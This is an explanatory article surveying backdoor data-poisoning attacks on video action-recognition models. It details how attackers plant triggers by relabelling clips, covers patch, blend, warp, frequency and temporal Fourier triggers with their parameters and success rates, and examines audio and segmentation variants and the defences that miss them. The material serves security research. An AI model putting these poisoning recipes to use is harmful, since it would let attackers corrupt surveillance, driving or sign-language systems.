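# Backdoor attacks on video action recognition: triggers spread over time and the defences that miss them

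## What is a backdoor in a video classifier?

A backdoor is a rule an attacker has trained into a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern (the trigger), it outputs a label the attacker chose in advance (the target class). Most research on backdoors concerns classifiers of still images. A video classifier takes a sequence of frames as input, so a trigger can change from frame to frame as well as across the image.

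Action recognition classifiers identify what a person in a video is doing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, describe hypothetical harms from a backdoor in such a system: a surveillance system could miss a crime, a self-driving car could misread a pedestrian, and an automated sign-language interpreter could translate "help" as "fine". In their experiments, they attacked models they had trained themselves on public datasets.

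### From a video to one label

A network for action recognition takes an input of fixed size, so software first picks a fixed number of frames, T, from the video. These frames form the clip. If each frame has height H, width W and three colour channels, the clip is an array of T × H × W × 3 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The network maps this array to one label from a fixed list. T is often 32. Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) sample 32 frames per video in *Look, Listen, and Attack*, and Li and colleagues do the same for most of their networks, padding videos that are too short with blank frames.

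The network processes only the frames sampled from a video, so an attacker's trigger on a single frame may not make it into the clip. Hammoud and colleagues point out that the usual test procedure also runs the model on several clips from the same video with different crops, which can cut off a trigger in a corner.

Video networks differ in how they combine frames. One of the earliest designs runs a 2D convolutional network on each frame separately, sliding small filters over the image and recording how strongly each one responds. A recurrent network then processes the results in order, carrying a running state from frame to frame. Other designs keep the 2D network and add modules that relate frames to one another. TSM, one of the three networks that Hammoud and colleagues attack, uses this approach.

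The filters in a 3D convolutional network cover a patch of pixels across a few consecutive frames, so a single filter can respond to movement. I3D gets its 3D filters by stretching those of a pretrained image network along the time axis. S3D and R(2+1)D split the 3D convolution into a spatial step and a temporal step, which takes less computation. SlowFast, the network on which Li and colleagues test defences, also uses 3D filters.

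Transformers such as TimeSformer use self-attention, which calculates how much weight each part of the input should give to every other part. This lets a frame draw directly on another frame far away in the clip. Li and colleagues feed TimeSformer only 8 frames because they start from weights already trained on 8-frame clips.

### The datasets

The experiments use small public datasets. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) introduced one with 27 hours of user-uploaded video showing 101 kinds of action. According to *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016), UCF-101 has 13,320 clips, at least 100 per class, at 240 × 320 pixels and 25 or 29 frames a second. The average clip therefore lasts about seven seconds, or some 180 frames, so a network that takes 32 frames uses fewer than one in five.

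HMDB-51 has about 7,000 clips in 51 classes. The Greek Sign Language dataset (GSL) has 40,785 recordings of 310 glosses, which are written words that stand for signs. Li and colleagues used only 50 of the glosses, chosen at random, to save computation.

*Look, Listen and Learn* (Arandjelovic and Zisserman, 2017) introduced Kinetics-Sounds, a set of about 19,000 ten-second clips in 34 classes that one can hear as well as see, such as playing the violin or bowling. The clips come from Kinetics, a much larger collection of YouTube clips, and are split into 15,000 for training and 1,900 each for validation and testing. Kinetics has since lost some of those classes, as *Audiovisual SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2020) notes, so the size of Kinetics-Sounds varies between studies. Hammoud and colleagues' video networks were pretrained on the full Kinetics-400, which has 306,245 clips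 in 400 classes according to *MultiBench* (2021).

### How an attacker plants the backdoor

Suppose a company trains a network to sort clips from a car-park camera into 100 actions, and an attacker wants it to label any clip containing the trigger as "waving". This hypothetical attack follows the standard procedure.

1. The attacker takes a training clip of a woman walking across the car park and adds the trigger, say a small white square in the corner of every frame.
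2. The attacker changes the label of that clip from "walking" to "waving". The woman is still plainly walking.
3. The attacker does the same to clips of running, climbing and so on, always with the same trigger and the same new label, and leaves the rest of the training set alone.
4. The company trains the network as usual, adjusting its weights until the outputs match the labels. Nothing that happens in the altered clips fits "waving". What they have in common is the white square, so the network can fit their labels by linking the square to "waving".
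5. Once the system is in use, a clip of somebody climbing a fence gets the label "climbing". The same clip with the white square gets the label "waving".

This is a dirty-label attack, because the altered samples carry false labels. If f is the trained network, x a clip, y its true label, t the target class and B the operation that adds the trigger, the attacker wants

f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = t

for as many clips as possible. When a single target class serves for clips of every other class, the attack is "all-to-one". Both Hammoud and colleagues and Li and colleagues study this form, with the first class in each dataset as the target.

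False labels are the attack's weak point, because anyone who watches the altered walking clip can see that nobody waves. In a clean-label attack, the attacker avoids this by adding the trigger only to clips that really do show waving and leaving their labels unchanged. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, demonstrated such an attack on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Clean-label attacks are harder because the network can already recognise the class from its content, with little reliance on the trigger. On the digits, success fell rapidly once Barni and colleagues altered less than 20% of the target class, whereas they cite 1 to 4% of corrupted samples as enough for attacks with false labels. If the attacker alters too many samples, the network comes to depend on the trigger and does worse on samples of that class without the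 trigger.

### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe an attack. Say the company has 5,000 training clips, 50 for each of its 100 actions, and 1,000 test clips, 10 for each action.

The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. If the attacker alters and relabels 500 of 5,000 clips, the rate is 10%. A clean-label attacker who alters 15 of the 50 waving clips has poisoned 30% of that class but only 0.3% of the whole set, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which total it refers to. Hammoud and colleagues poison 10% of the whole set, Li and colleagues poison 20% of the samples in each class, and Barni and colleagues report rates for the target class alone.

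The percentage can also be misleading because false clips can far outnumber genuine ones in the target class, which gives the network many examples of the trigger. In the car-park example, a rate of 10% puts 500 false "waving" clips beside 50 genuine ones. On UCF-101, a rate of 20% across the hundred other classes would put about twenty false clips in the target class for every genuine one, if all classes were the same size. (This ratio is calculated from the stated rate; Li and colleagues do not report it.)

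Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test clips without a trigger. If the network labels 840 of the 1,000 test clips correctly, its clean accuracy is 84%. The attacker wants this to stay close to the accuracy of a network trained without a backdoor, so that the company doesn't notice the backdoor.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test clips that the network assigns to the target class. The attacker adds the trigger to the 990 test clips that do not show waving; if the network classifies 960 of them as "waving", the ASR is 97%. Hammoud and colleagues leave out clips that already belong to the target class, as this example does. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the ASR over the whole test set. Including the target-class clips hardly changes the result with a hundred classes, but it could change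 a low ASR by several percentage points with ten classes of equal size.

### Who the attacker may be

The weaker kind of attacker only contributes training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) imagine an insider on a data-collection team who can add a few samples with labels of their own choosing. The insider does not know the network's design, has not seen the rest of the training set and cannot alter the training process. Even so, about 50 poisoned images among roughly 600,000, less than 0.01% of the set, gave an ASR above 90% on a face-recognition system.

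Li and colleagues also assume this kind of attacker, who knows the list of classes and can inject mislabelled clips but does not know the network. Their main experiments, however, give the attacker control of a fifth of every class, far more than an insider with 50 images would have. The attacker also adds the trigger after the video has been reduced to 32 frames, which requires knowing how the victim samples frames. Li and colleagues acknowledge this second assumption and run a separate test without it.

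The stronger attacker trains the model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and sends the data and the network's design to an outside party, which returns the trained weights. That party can add samples, change labels, alter settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand, but it cannot change the design the user specified. The user checks only the model's accuracy on a validation set the trainer has not seen, and a backdoored model passes because no validation sample contains the trigger. Someone who downloads a pretrained model and adapts it to a new task runs a similar risk. Hammoud and colleagues adopt this threat model for video.

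An attacker who controls training can refine the backdoor. In *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), the trigger is a slight warping of the image. Nguyen and Tran found that ordinary poisoning taught their networks to detect pixel-level artefacts of the warp instead of the warp itself. They added a "noise mode", which also trained the network on correctly labelled images with other, random warps, so that only the secret warp would set off the backdoor.

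The kind of attacker determines what the victim can examine. A company that trained on a contributor's data still has the poisoned clips and can search for them, but a user who receives a finished model from an outside trainer can examine only the model.

### Five triggers from image research

Hammoud et al. and Li et al. take the same five triggers from work on still images and apply them to the frames of a video. Each trigger defines a change to a single image.

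In the BadNet attack, Gu and colleagues use a patch as the trigger, either a few bright pixels in the corner of a handwritten digit or a square the size of a sticky note on a stop sign. Li and colleagues use a white square of 21 × 21 pixels in the top right corner of each frame, which covers a little under 1% of the frame.

Blend, from Chen and colleagues, lays a second picture faintly over the original, so that each pixel value x becomes (1 − α)x + αk, where k is the matching pixel of the overlay and α sets the overlay's strength. Li and colleagues' video experiments use a Hello Kitty cartoon as the overlay, with α = 0.15.

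SIG, from Barni and colleagues, adds faint vertical stripes to a picture. It adds Δ sin(2πjf/m) to each pixel in column j, where m is the number of columns, f is the number of waves across the picture and Δ is their height. Li and colleagues set Δ to 20, on the scale from 0 to 255, and f to 6.

WaNet shifts pixels slightly and adds no new content. Nguyen and Tran draw a random shift for each point on a coarse k × k grid, scale the shifts by a strength s, and interpolate smoothly between the points to get a shift for every pixel.

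*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) presents FTrojan, an attack that uses the discrete cosine transform. The transform rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of cosine patterns, from coarse to fine. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. The attacker changes the coefficients of one medium and one fine pattern in the colour channels, where the eye is less sensitive, then reverses the transform. This spreads a tiny change over the entire block.

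The video versions sometimes differ from the original attacks. SIG began as a clean-label attack, but Hammoud and colleagues relabel the poisoned clips for all five triggers. Li and colleagues adjusted the settings to make the attacks effective on video, which probably made WaNet easier to see. Nguyen and Tran describe their warp as almost invisible when k is below 6 and s is below 0.75, and they used k = 4 and s = 0.5. Li and colleagues use k = 8 and s = 1, so their finding that WaNet is relatively easy to see applies to a stronger warp than the one Nguyen and Tran proposed.

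## Do image triggers still work when they are put on every frame?

The two earliest studies of backdoors in action recognition gave opposite answers. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, put an image trigger on every frame and got an ASR of 1.1%. Hammoud and colleagues tried five image triggers on every frame and almost always got more than 95%. Both groups attacked I3D on UCF-101, but differences in how they designed their attacks explain most of the disagreement.

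### What time changes for the attacker

In a 32-frame clip, an attacker can put a trigger on every frame, a few frames or only one. Hammoud and colleagues call a trigger static if it is the same on every frame and dynamic if it changes from frame to frame. Altering fewer frames makes the attack harder to notice.

An attacker who alters only some frames risks having sampling skip them. If the software picks 32 of a video's 180 frames at random, a trigger on one frame has an 18% chance of reaching the network. If the attacker alters ten frames, the chance that at least one is sampled is about 87%, and if the attacker alters every frame, it is 100%. These figures are only an illustration, because real sampling is more regular. Altering more frames does not protect a corner patch from cropping.

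An attacker who trained the network can avoid both problems. Hammoud and colleagues point out that this attacker knows how the software prepares its input and can submit a video that already has 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, so there is nothing to sample or crop. This doesn't work if the system only accepts longer videos.

### A clean-label attack that failed on video

Zhao and colleagues started with a clean-label attack that Turner, Tsipras and Madry had designed for images. The attacker first adds faint noise to make the pictures' content harder for a network to recognise, then adds a fixed patch for the network to rely on instead.

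Zhao and colleagues tested this attack under increasingly difficult conditions. Each time, they poisoned 30% of the target class and used a patch covering about 1% of the picture.

| Data | Classes | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images of 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-100, images of 32 × 32 pixels | 100 | 43.7 |
| Part of VOC2012, images of 224 × 224 pixels | 10 | 25.2 |
| Part of UCF-101, video | 10 | 47.2 |
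| All of UCF-101, video | 101 | 1.1 |

They concluded that image attacks tend to fail under four conditions: inputs with more dimensions, high resolution, many classes with few examples each, and correct labels.

These results don't single out time as the obstacle. The attack did better on ten classes of video than on ten classes of large photographs, and it collapsed only when the number of video classes rose to 101. That change also reduced the amount of poison. Thirty per cent of one class is about 3% of a ten-class dataset but only 0.3% of UCF-101. (Zhao and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it is a rough one, because they used a different network for the photographs.)

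### An optimised patch

To make a clean-label attack work on video, Zhao and colleagues replaced the arbitrary patch with one that already pushes the network's output towards the target class. The attacker needs the training data and must know which network design the victim will use.

The attacker begins by training a network F of that design on clean data. The next step is to fill a small square in the bottom right corner with random pixels and lay it over videos from all the other classes. If m is a mask that equals 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and p is the content of the square, a video x becomes

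x̃ = (1 − m)x + mp.

The attacker then looks for the p that makes F label these videos as the target class t. This means minimising the loss L, which is large when F gives t a low probability. At each step the attacker picks ten videos at random, calculates how the loss would change with each pixel of the patch, and moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss:

p ← p − α sign(∂L/∂p).

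Zhao and colleagues used α = 1 and 2,000 steps to produce one patch that works across videos. They call this patch a universal adversarial trigger.

The attacker also adds noise to the clips to be poisoned, which are genuine clips of the target class, such as people applying eye make-up. The noise changes each pixel by at most 16 units and is chosen so that F no longer recognises the action. One version of the noise pushes F towards giving every class the same probability, and the other pushes it towards a wrong class. A viewer still sees somebody applying eye make-up, so the label still fits. The attacker then adds the patch to these clips and puts them back in the training set. At test time, the attacker adds only the patch.

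With a patch of 20 × 20 pixels and 30% of the target class poisoned, the ASR on I3D reached 82.2% on UCF-101 and 81.7% on HMDB-51. On UCF-101 that took only 30 poisoned clips. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with ten different target classes and got between 70.2% and 91.3%, while the original image attack never exceeded 3.8%. The size of the patch also mattered: the ASR was 61.2% at 16 × 16 pixels and 93.7% at 28 × 28. (They give the area of the smaller patch as 0.005% of the frame, but 16 × 16 pixels is about 0.5% of a 224 × 224 frame.)

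Most of the gain came from optimising the patch. Without noise on the clips, the optimised patch reached 61.1% on UCF-101, and the noise added 16 to 21 points. The same noise did not help a fixed patch, which stayed at 0% on UCF-101 and never exceeded 1.4% on HMDB-51. Zhao and colleagues also tried a patch with a different random pattern on each frame, which never exceeded 4.1%. So changing a trigger over time was not enough to make a clean-label attack work.

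Some of the 82.2% may not come from the backdoor. The attacker optimises the patch to fool a clean network, so it might fool the victim's network to some extent even without poisoned training data. The tables of success rates include no unpoisoned network for comparison. The poisoning clearly has some effect, though, because the ASR changed with the number of poisoned clips. It was above 60% when Zhao and colleagues poisoned between 20% and 70% of the class, and it fell to almost zero when they poisoned all of it. They suspect that with no clean examples left, the network never learns the class features that the patch imitates.

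The effect of very low poisoning rates is less clear. Zhao and colleagues report an ASR of 68.1% with 0.001% of the dataset poisoned, but that would be less than one clip of UCF-101. They probably mean a fraction of 0.001, or 0.1%, which would be about a tenth of the target class. Elsewhere they say that the attack has already weakened sharply at that level.

The attack also weakened when the network's input changed. With random sampling, cropping and rotation of the frames, the ASR fell to 56.3%. Zhao and colleagues also combined the usual network, which receives colour frames, with one that receives optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves between frames. They poisoned 70% of the target class, and the ASR was 68.5% for the colour network, 15.2% for the flow network and 54.7% for the two together. The patch was a poor trigger for the flow network because the attacker had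 optimised its colours and not its motion.

Li and colleagues object that Zhao's attack is impractical because it assumes access to the clean training set. Zhao's attacker does need this access, but Li's attacker has it too. I think the stronger objection concerns the network.

Zhao's attacker must know the victim model's design and train a copy of it before attacking, whereas Li's attacker can choose a trigger without using a network.

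### Relabelled clips give a very different result

In a 2024 paper at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR, Hammoud and colleagues used the simple triggers again but changed the labels. They fine-tuned a pretrained I3D on three datasets, after poisoning 10% of the videos in each training set and relabelling them as the target class. The trigger was on all 32 frames in training and at test time.

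They tested each of the five image triggers in a static and a dynamic version. The dynamic versions change on every frame: BadNet moves its patch, SIG changes the frequency of its stripes, WaNet uses a new warp, FTrojan alters a different cosine pattern, and Blend overlays new random noise instead of a picture. The table gives the ASR in per cent, static first and dynamic second.

| Trigger | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-Sounds |
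|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.63 / 99.97 | 98.89 / 99.54 | 99.09 / 99.74 |
| Blend | 99.26 / 99.44 | 86.73 / 95.95 | 97.54 / 95.79 |
| SIG | 99.97 / 100.00 | 99.80 / 100.00 | 99.87 / 100.00 |
| WaNet | 99.84 / 99.79 | 99.61 / 99.80 | 99.09 / 99.61 |
| FTrojan | 99.34 / 99.34 | 97.52 / 98.69 | 97.86 / 95.27 |

All but one of the thirty results are above 95%. The backdoors also did little harm to clean accuracy. The largest drop was 2.6 percentage points, on HMDB-51, and on the other two datasets every poisoned network did at least as well as the unpoisoned one.

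Hammoud and colleagues say that dynamic triggers almost always improve both the ASR and clean accuracy. Their tables support this only for the ASR, which rose in 11 of the 15 comparisons and fell in three. Clean accuracy rose in five and fell in eight. Most of the differences are very small. The one large gain was for Blend on HMDB-51, where the dynamic trigger also used noise instead of a picture, so the gain may have nothing to do with changing the trigger over time.

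Li and colleagues describe earlier video attacks as putting identical triggers on every frame, whereas their own method spreads a single pattern over the whole clip. But Hammoud and colleagues had already tested dynamic triggers, which vary over time, though without a fixed pattern linking one frame to the next.

Image triggers also had high success rates on models other than I3D. On UCF-101, Hammoud and colleagues' static image triggers succeeded between 97.8% and 100% of the time on SlowFast and TSM. Li and colleagues repeated all five attacks on SlowFast with a fifth of each class poisoned. Four of the triggers had success rates between 95.3% and 99.9%, and FTrojan had 83.4%, which they attribute to its gentler changes to the picture. Training time may also have contributed, since Li and colleagues trained for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and Hammoud and colleagues trained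 for 40 on this dataset.

With relabelled clips, image triggers leave very little room to improve the ASR. A trigger spread over the whole clip therefore needs some other advantage, such as being harder to see or harder for a defence to find.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hammoud and colleagues present their results as contradicting those of Zhao and colleagues. But Zhao and colleagues kept the correct labels and poisoned 0.3% of UCF-101, while Hammoud and colleagues used false labels and poisoned 10%.

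Each of these differences favours the dirty-label attack. False labels make the network rely on the trigger, and more poisoned clips give it more chances to learn the connection.

A clean-label attack can't poison enough of UCF-101 to make the comparison fair. It alters clips in only one class, which makes up about 1% of the dataset. The comparison needs a dirty-label attack that poisons 0.3% of the dataset, and neither study includes one. It therefore isn't possible to tell how much of the gap comes from the labels and how much from the amount of poison.

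Both sets of results can be right. Zhao and colleagues showed that one simple patch fails in a clean-label attack on a dataset with many small classes. Their broader claim, that existing image attacks are far less effective on video, does not hold for dirty-label attacks that use a lot of poisoned data.

### How many frames need the trigger?

The results so far come from clips with the trigger on all 32 frames. In a supplement to their paper, Hammoud and colleagues also report results for triggers on 1, 8 or 16 frames. The table shows the ASR in per cent for static triggers, with UCF-101 first and Kinetics-Sounds second. The last column repeats the 32-frame results.

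| Trigger | 1 frame | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 92.62 / 83.03 | 99.58 / 98.64 | 99.68 / 99.16 | 99.63 / 99.09 |
| Blend | 65.15 / 49.09 | 96.25 / 91.97 | 98.57 / 96.63 | 99.26 / 97.54 |
| SIG | 95.27 / 88.93 | 99.58 / 96.44 | 99.95 / 98.70 | 99.97 / 99.87 |
| WaNet | 69.84 / 17.81 | 94.90 / 90.16 | 98.36 / 92.42 | 99.84 / 99.09 |
| FTrojan | 3.52 / 5.25 | 3.75 / 5.76 | 95.00 / 5.95 | 99.34 / 97.86 |

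A patch or a set of stripes works fairly well on a single frame. Four of the five triggers reach an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90% with eight frames, a quarter of the clip. FTrojan, which makes the faintest changes, needs far more frames. On UCF-101 its ASR rises from 3.75% with eight frames to 95% with sixteen, and on Kinetics-Sounds even sixteen frames are too few. Repeating a faint trigger across the clip seems to allow the network to learn it.

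Dynamic triggers did not reliably help here either. Dynamic FTrojan got 96.33% with eight frames on UCF-101, where the static version had failed, but it failed with eight frames on Kinetics-Sounds. Static and dynamic triggers gave different results even when only one frame was poisoned and the trigger could not change within the clip. For SIG on Kinetics-Sounds, the static version got 88.93% and the dynamic version 69.17%. This could be chance, or the dynamic trigger may differ from one clip to the next and give the network a less consistent pattern to learn. Either way, this gap is a reason not to read much into the small differences between static and dynamic triggers on whole clips.

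These tests used the same number of poisoned frames in training and at test time. Hammoud and colleagues also varied the two numbers separately on UCF-101 and found that training with one poisoned frame per clip gave the best results overall, however many frames carried the trigger at test time. A network that has learned to react to one triggered frame will usually react to several. They therefore advise an attacker to train for the worst case, in which only one triggered frame survives sampling. This advice can hardly apply to FTrojan, since the network learned almost nothing from a single frame with that trigger.

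### Lag, blur and compression glitches

Hammoud and colleagues tested three triggers that resemble ordinary video faults (frame lag, motion blur and compression glitches) and so don't look suspicious the way a white square does. These triggers needed only a few frames. According to the paper's supplement, blur and glitches affected five frames per clip, and lag affected two on UCF-101 and three on the other datasets.

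The ASR on I3D was between 97.2% and 99.9% for all three faults on all three datasets. On UCF-101, SlowFast and TSM were about as vulnerable, with ASRs between 98.0% and 100.0%.

Frame lag is the most interesting of the three for the question of time, because a stutter can lie entirely in the order and timing of the frames. Someone looking at the frames one at a time could then find nothing wrong with them. The attack's success shows that a video network can learn a trigger that depends on how frames relate to one another, and that attackers can make one without a transform of the clip.

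Natural faults also occur by accident, so an innocent video with the same kind of lag could set off the backdoor and draw attention to it. Clean accuracy only partly measures this risk, because it depends on how many test clips happen to have the fault. With frame lag, clean accuracy fell by one percentage point on UCF-101 and 1.6 on HMDB-51, and rose slightly on Kinetics-Sounds.

Hammoud and colleagues also tested three image defences against some of these attacks, and the natural triggers generally got past them more easily than the image triggers did.

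### Attacks that use sound

Some systems use a video's soundtrack as well as its frames. Hammoud and colleagues trained an audio network on Kinetics-Sounds using spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has at each pitch over time. They tried two triggers, a quiet tone at 800 Hz and noise confined to the band between 5 and 6 kHz. The ASR was about 96% for both. However, the network's clean accuracy was low even without a backdoor, at 49.2%, and was about 47% with one.

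They then combined audio and video networks in two ways. In late fusion, each network makes its own prediction and the system adds up their scores. In early fusion, a single classifier makes a prediction from both networks' features.

| What the attacker poisons | Late fusion, ASR (%) | Early fusion, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 71.0–77.9 | 92.2–93.7 |
| Video only | 63.4–75.1 | 98.2–99.8 |
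| Both | 99.3–100 | 99.8–100 |

Hammoud and colleagues say in their abstract that attacking one modality is enough for a high ASR. As the table shows and they explain in the paper, this is true of early fusion but much less so of late fusion, where the clean network's output still favours the correct class and sometimes outweighs the backdoored network's. Even the weak audio network reduced the ASR of the video attacks to between 63% and 75%.

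Hammoud and colleagues suggest using this as a defence. A company could pay an outside party to train the expensive video network but train the cheaper audio network itself, then combine the two networks' predictions. This would make attacks less reliable, but most triggered clips would still get the attacker's label.

### Image triggers on other video models

An image trigger that works on a classifier may not work on a model with a different task. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, studied SAM2, a model that traces objects through a video. The user marks an object with a point, a box or an outline, and SAM2 produces a mask showing which pixels belong to that object in each frame. The attacker wants SAM2 to return an empty mask whenever the trigger is present.

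Zhang and colleagues tested four image triggers on video frames: BadNet, Blend, WaNet and FIBA, which mixes the coarse structure of another picture into the frame. They poisoned 5% of the training data and paired the triggered frames with empty masks. On the DAVIS dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 3.4% and 4.0% when the user marked the object with a point. An unpoisoned model already returned empty masks for 2.1% of frames, so the attacks added little. The ASR was zero when the user marked the object with a box or an outline, and on a second dataset, LVOS, it was zero for every kind of prompt.

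Their explanation is that the user's prompt keeps the model focused on the object. They compared the adjustments that training would make to SAM2's image encoder for a clean frame and for the same frame with a BadNet patch. The two adjustments usually pointed in similar directions, so training did little to make the encoder process triggered frames differently. Attention maps also showed the model concentrating on the marked object instead of the patch.

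Zhang and colleagues then kept the same triggers but changed the training. They trained the encoder to give all triggered frames the same internal representation, without changing how it represented clean frames. They then trained the part that draws the mask to turn this shared representation into an empty mask. With point prompts on DAVIS, the ASR rose to 93.0% for BadNet, 95.3% for Blend, 85.5% for WaNet and 64.9% for FIBA. The attack worked less often with outlines as prompts, but the ASR still reached 66.1%.

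The triggers were therefore usable, but ordinary poisoning had failed to teach them to the model. The two-stage attack requires control of the training itself, so someone who only contributes training data cannot carry it out. The result is also for segmentation models, which, unlike action classifiers, receive a user's prompt telling them what to look for.

Research in 2026 has extended to models that generate video. *BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) froze the output of an interactive video generator in 26.4% to 69.4% of tests with image triggers, and in 91.0% with a trigger in the user's movement commands. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked a driving world model, which predicts the next frames of a road scene. The model erased an oncoming delivery rider in 92.5% of tests when the rider appeared in all four input frames.

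## How is one trigger spread over the frames of a clip?

A white square on all 32 frames repeats the same small pattern. Li and colleagues instead wanted a single pattern that runs through the whole clip, with a different part in each frame. They required the trigger to change each pixel only slightly, so that people don't notice it, and to span the entire video, so that defences built for images miss it.

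To make such a pattern, Li and colleagues convert the whole clip into a set of coefficients, treating time as a third axis. They then change some of the coefficients and convert the result back into video. Earlier attacks on image classifiers, such as FTrojan, did this to one image at a time. *WPDA* (2024), which presents another such attack, describes two more: Feng and colleagues changed the strengths of an image's Fourier waves, and Drager and colleagues put a trigger picture into an image's coarsest wavelet components.

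### Writing a clip as a sum of waves

The main version of the attack uses the Fourier transform, which describes a signal as a sum of waves. For example, suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in every frame of a four-frame clip. Its Fourier transform has four coefficients, numbered 0 to 3. Coefficient 0 gives the constant part, and each other coefficient k gives the strength of a wave that completes k cycles during the clip. Adding up the constant part and the waves, then dividing by the number of frames, gives back the pixel's brightness in each frame.

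Adding 4 to coefficient 1 produces a wave of height 1 after the division by four. The wave completes one cycle, so the four frames change by +1, 0, −1 and 0. Adding 4 to coefficient 2 as well produces a faster wave, which changes the frames by +1, −1, +1 and −1. Together, these two small changes to the coefficients alter three of the four frames, and the pixel's brightness becomes 102, 99, 100 and 99.

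In an image, the waves are stripes. One index gives the number of cycles from top to bottom and another the number from left to right, and together they set the direction and width of the stripes. A clip adds a third, temporal index for the number of cycles each pixel goes through over time, so the stripes move. A higher temporal index makes them move faster.

For a clip v with T frames of height H and width W, the standard formula is

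v(t, y, x) = (1/N) Σ r(k₀, k₁, k₂) · e^(2πi(k₀t/T + k₁y/H + k₂x/W)),

where N = T × H × W, the sum runs over all combinations of the three indices, and r(k₀, k₁, k₂) is the coefficient of one wave. The expression e^(iθ) is shorthand for cos θ + i sin θ, where i is the square root of −1. The coefficients are complex numbers because each has to record both the height of its wave and the point in the cycle at which the wave starts.

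### Three steps

Li and colleagues describe their method for any transform of this kind.

1. The attacker chooses a set of basis clips b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, such that every video is a weighted sum of them: v = Σ rₙbₙ. In the Fourier version, each basis clip is one wave of moving stripes. The basis clips have to vary over time, or the trigger would look the same in every frame.
2. The attacker picks a set I of coefficients and adds the same number δ to each of them. The other coefficients stay as they are.
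3. The attacker adds the basis clips back together with the new weights. Some of the resulting values may be fractions or lie outside the range from 0 to 255, so a final operation Π turns them into valid pixel values.

In one line, the operation that adds the trigger is

B(v) = Π( Σ (rₙ + δ·1[n ∈ I]) bₙ ),

where 1[n ∈ I] equals 1 if coefficient n is in the chosen set and 0 otherwise.

The Fourier version needs an extra step. The coefficients of a real-valued video come in mirrored pairs, and the attack changes only one of each pair, which leaves an imaginary part in the pixel values. Li and colleagues therefore replace each value a + ib with its magnitude, √(a² + b²), before they cap values at 255.

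### The trigger is the same for every video

Multiplying out the formula separates the video from the trigger:

Σ (rₙ + δ·1[n ∈ I]) bₙ = v + δ Σ bₙ, where the last sum covers only the coefficients in I.

The second term doesn't depend on v, so the attacker could calculate it once, store it as a clip and add it to any video without transforming that video. The transform is a way of designing the pattern, and the victim's network receives an ordinary video with a fixed pattern added to it.

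This makes the trigger similar to SIG, except that SIG's stripes correspond to a single wave with a temporal index of zero, while Li and colleagues add thousands of moving waves. WaNet is a different kind of trigger because the change it makes to each pixel depends on the surrounding picture. Li and colleagues write that triggers introduced in an alternative space depend on the input. That is true of WaNet, but with their own transforms, only what happens in the last step depends on the input.

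The last step does make small differences between videos. A pixel that is already at 255 cannot get brighter. Taking the magnitude also affects dark pixels more than bright ones. If the pattern's value at some pixel is 2 + 2i, a pixel of brightness 100 becomes 102.02, almost exactly 100 plus the real part. A black pixel becomes 2.83. The pattern can therefore only brighten black areas, including the blank frames that pad short videos.

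### How large is the change?

In Li and colleagues' main experiments, the clip has 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, so N is about 1.6 million for each colour channel. They add δ = 50,000 to 6,250 coefficients, or 0.4% of the total. These coefficients span ten consecutive temporal indices, with the same 25 × 25 combinations of vertical and horizontal indices, chosen at random, used at each one.

The conversion back to pixels divides that number by N, so each changed coefficient adds a wave only 50,000 / 1,605,632 ≈ 0.03 grey levels high. One such wave alone is too faint for any screen to show.

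The 6,250 waves together make a larger change. Their combined energy, meaning the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, follows directly from the coefficients, because the Fourier transform preserves energy apart from a fixed scale factor. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) relies on the same property for images: with suitable scaling, the distance between a clean and a triggered sample is the same in frequencies as in pixels. The mean squared change here is

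½ × 6,250 × (50,000 / N)² ≈ 3.03,

where the factor of ½ leaves out the imaginary part. The square root is 1.74, so a typical pixel changes by between one and two grey levels out of 255. (This figure and the other calculations of the trigger's size and position below follow from the printed settings. Li and colleagues do not report them.)

The pattern is much brighter than its average in the top left pixel of the first frame. Every wave peaks there, because t, y and x are all zero and e⁰ = 1, so the 6,250 contributions add up to about 195 grey levels. The same effect is weaker along the rest of the top row and the left column. Together, that row and column hold less than 1% of the pixels but about a fifth of the pattern's energy. A one-pixel line at the edge of a frame is easy to overlook, but it contradicts the description of the trigger as changing every pixel only slightly.

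### Can people see it?

Li and colleagues did not ask people to look for the triggers. They used two standard measures of image quality instead.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the original pixels and the altered ones:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE).

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher number means a smaller change. Halving the typical change to a pixel adds about 6 decibels. The mean squared change of 3.03 calculated above gives a PSNR of 43.3 decibels. On a completely black video it would be 40.3, because the imaginary part then counts in full.

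The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two pictures by their average brightness, their contrast and the way their pixels vary together. It equals 1 for identical pictures. It usually falls more when a change destroys visible structure than when a change slightly brightens the whole picture.

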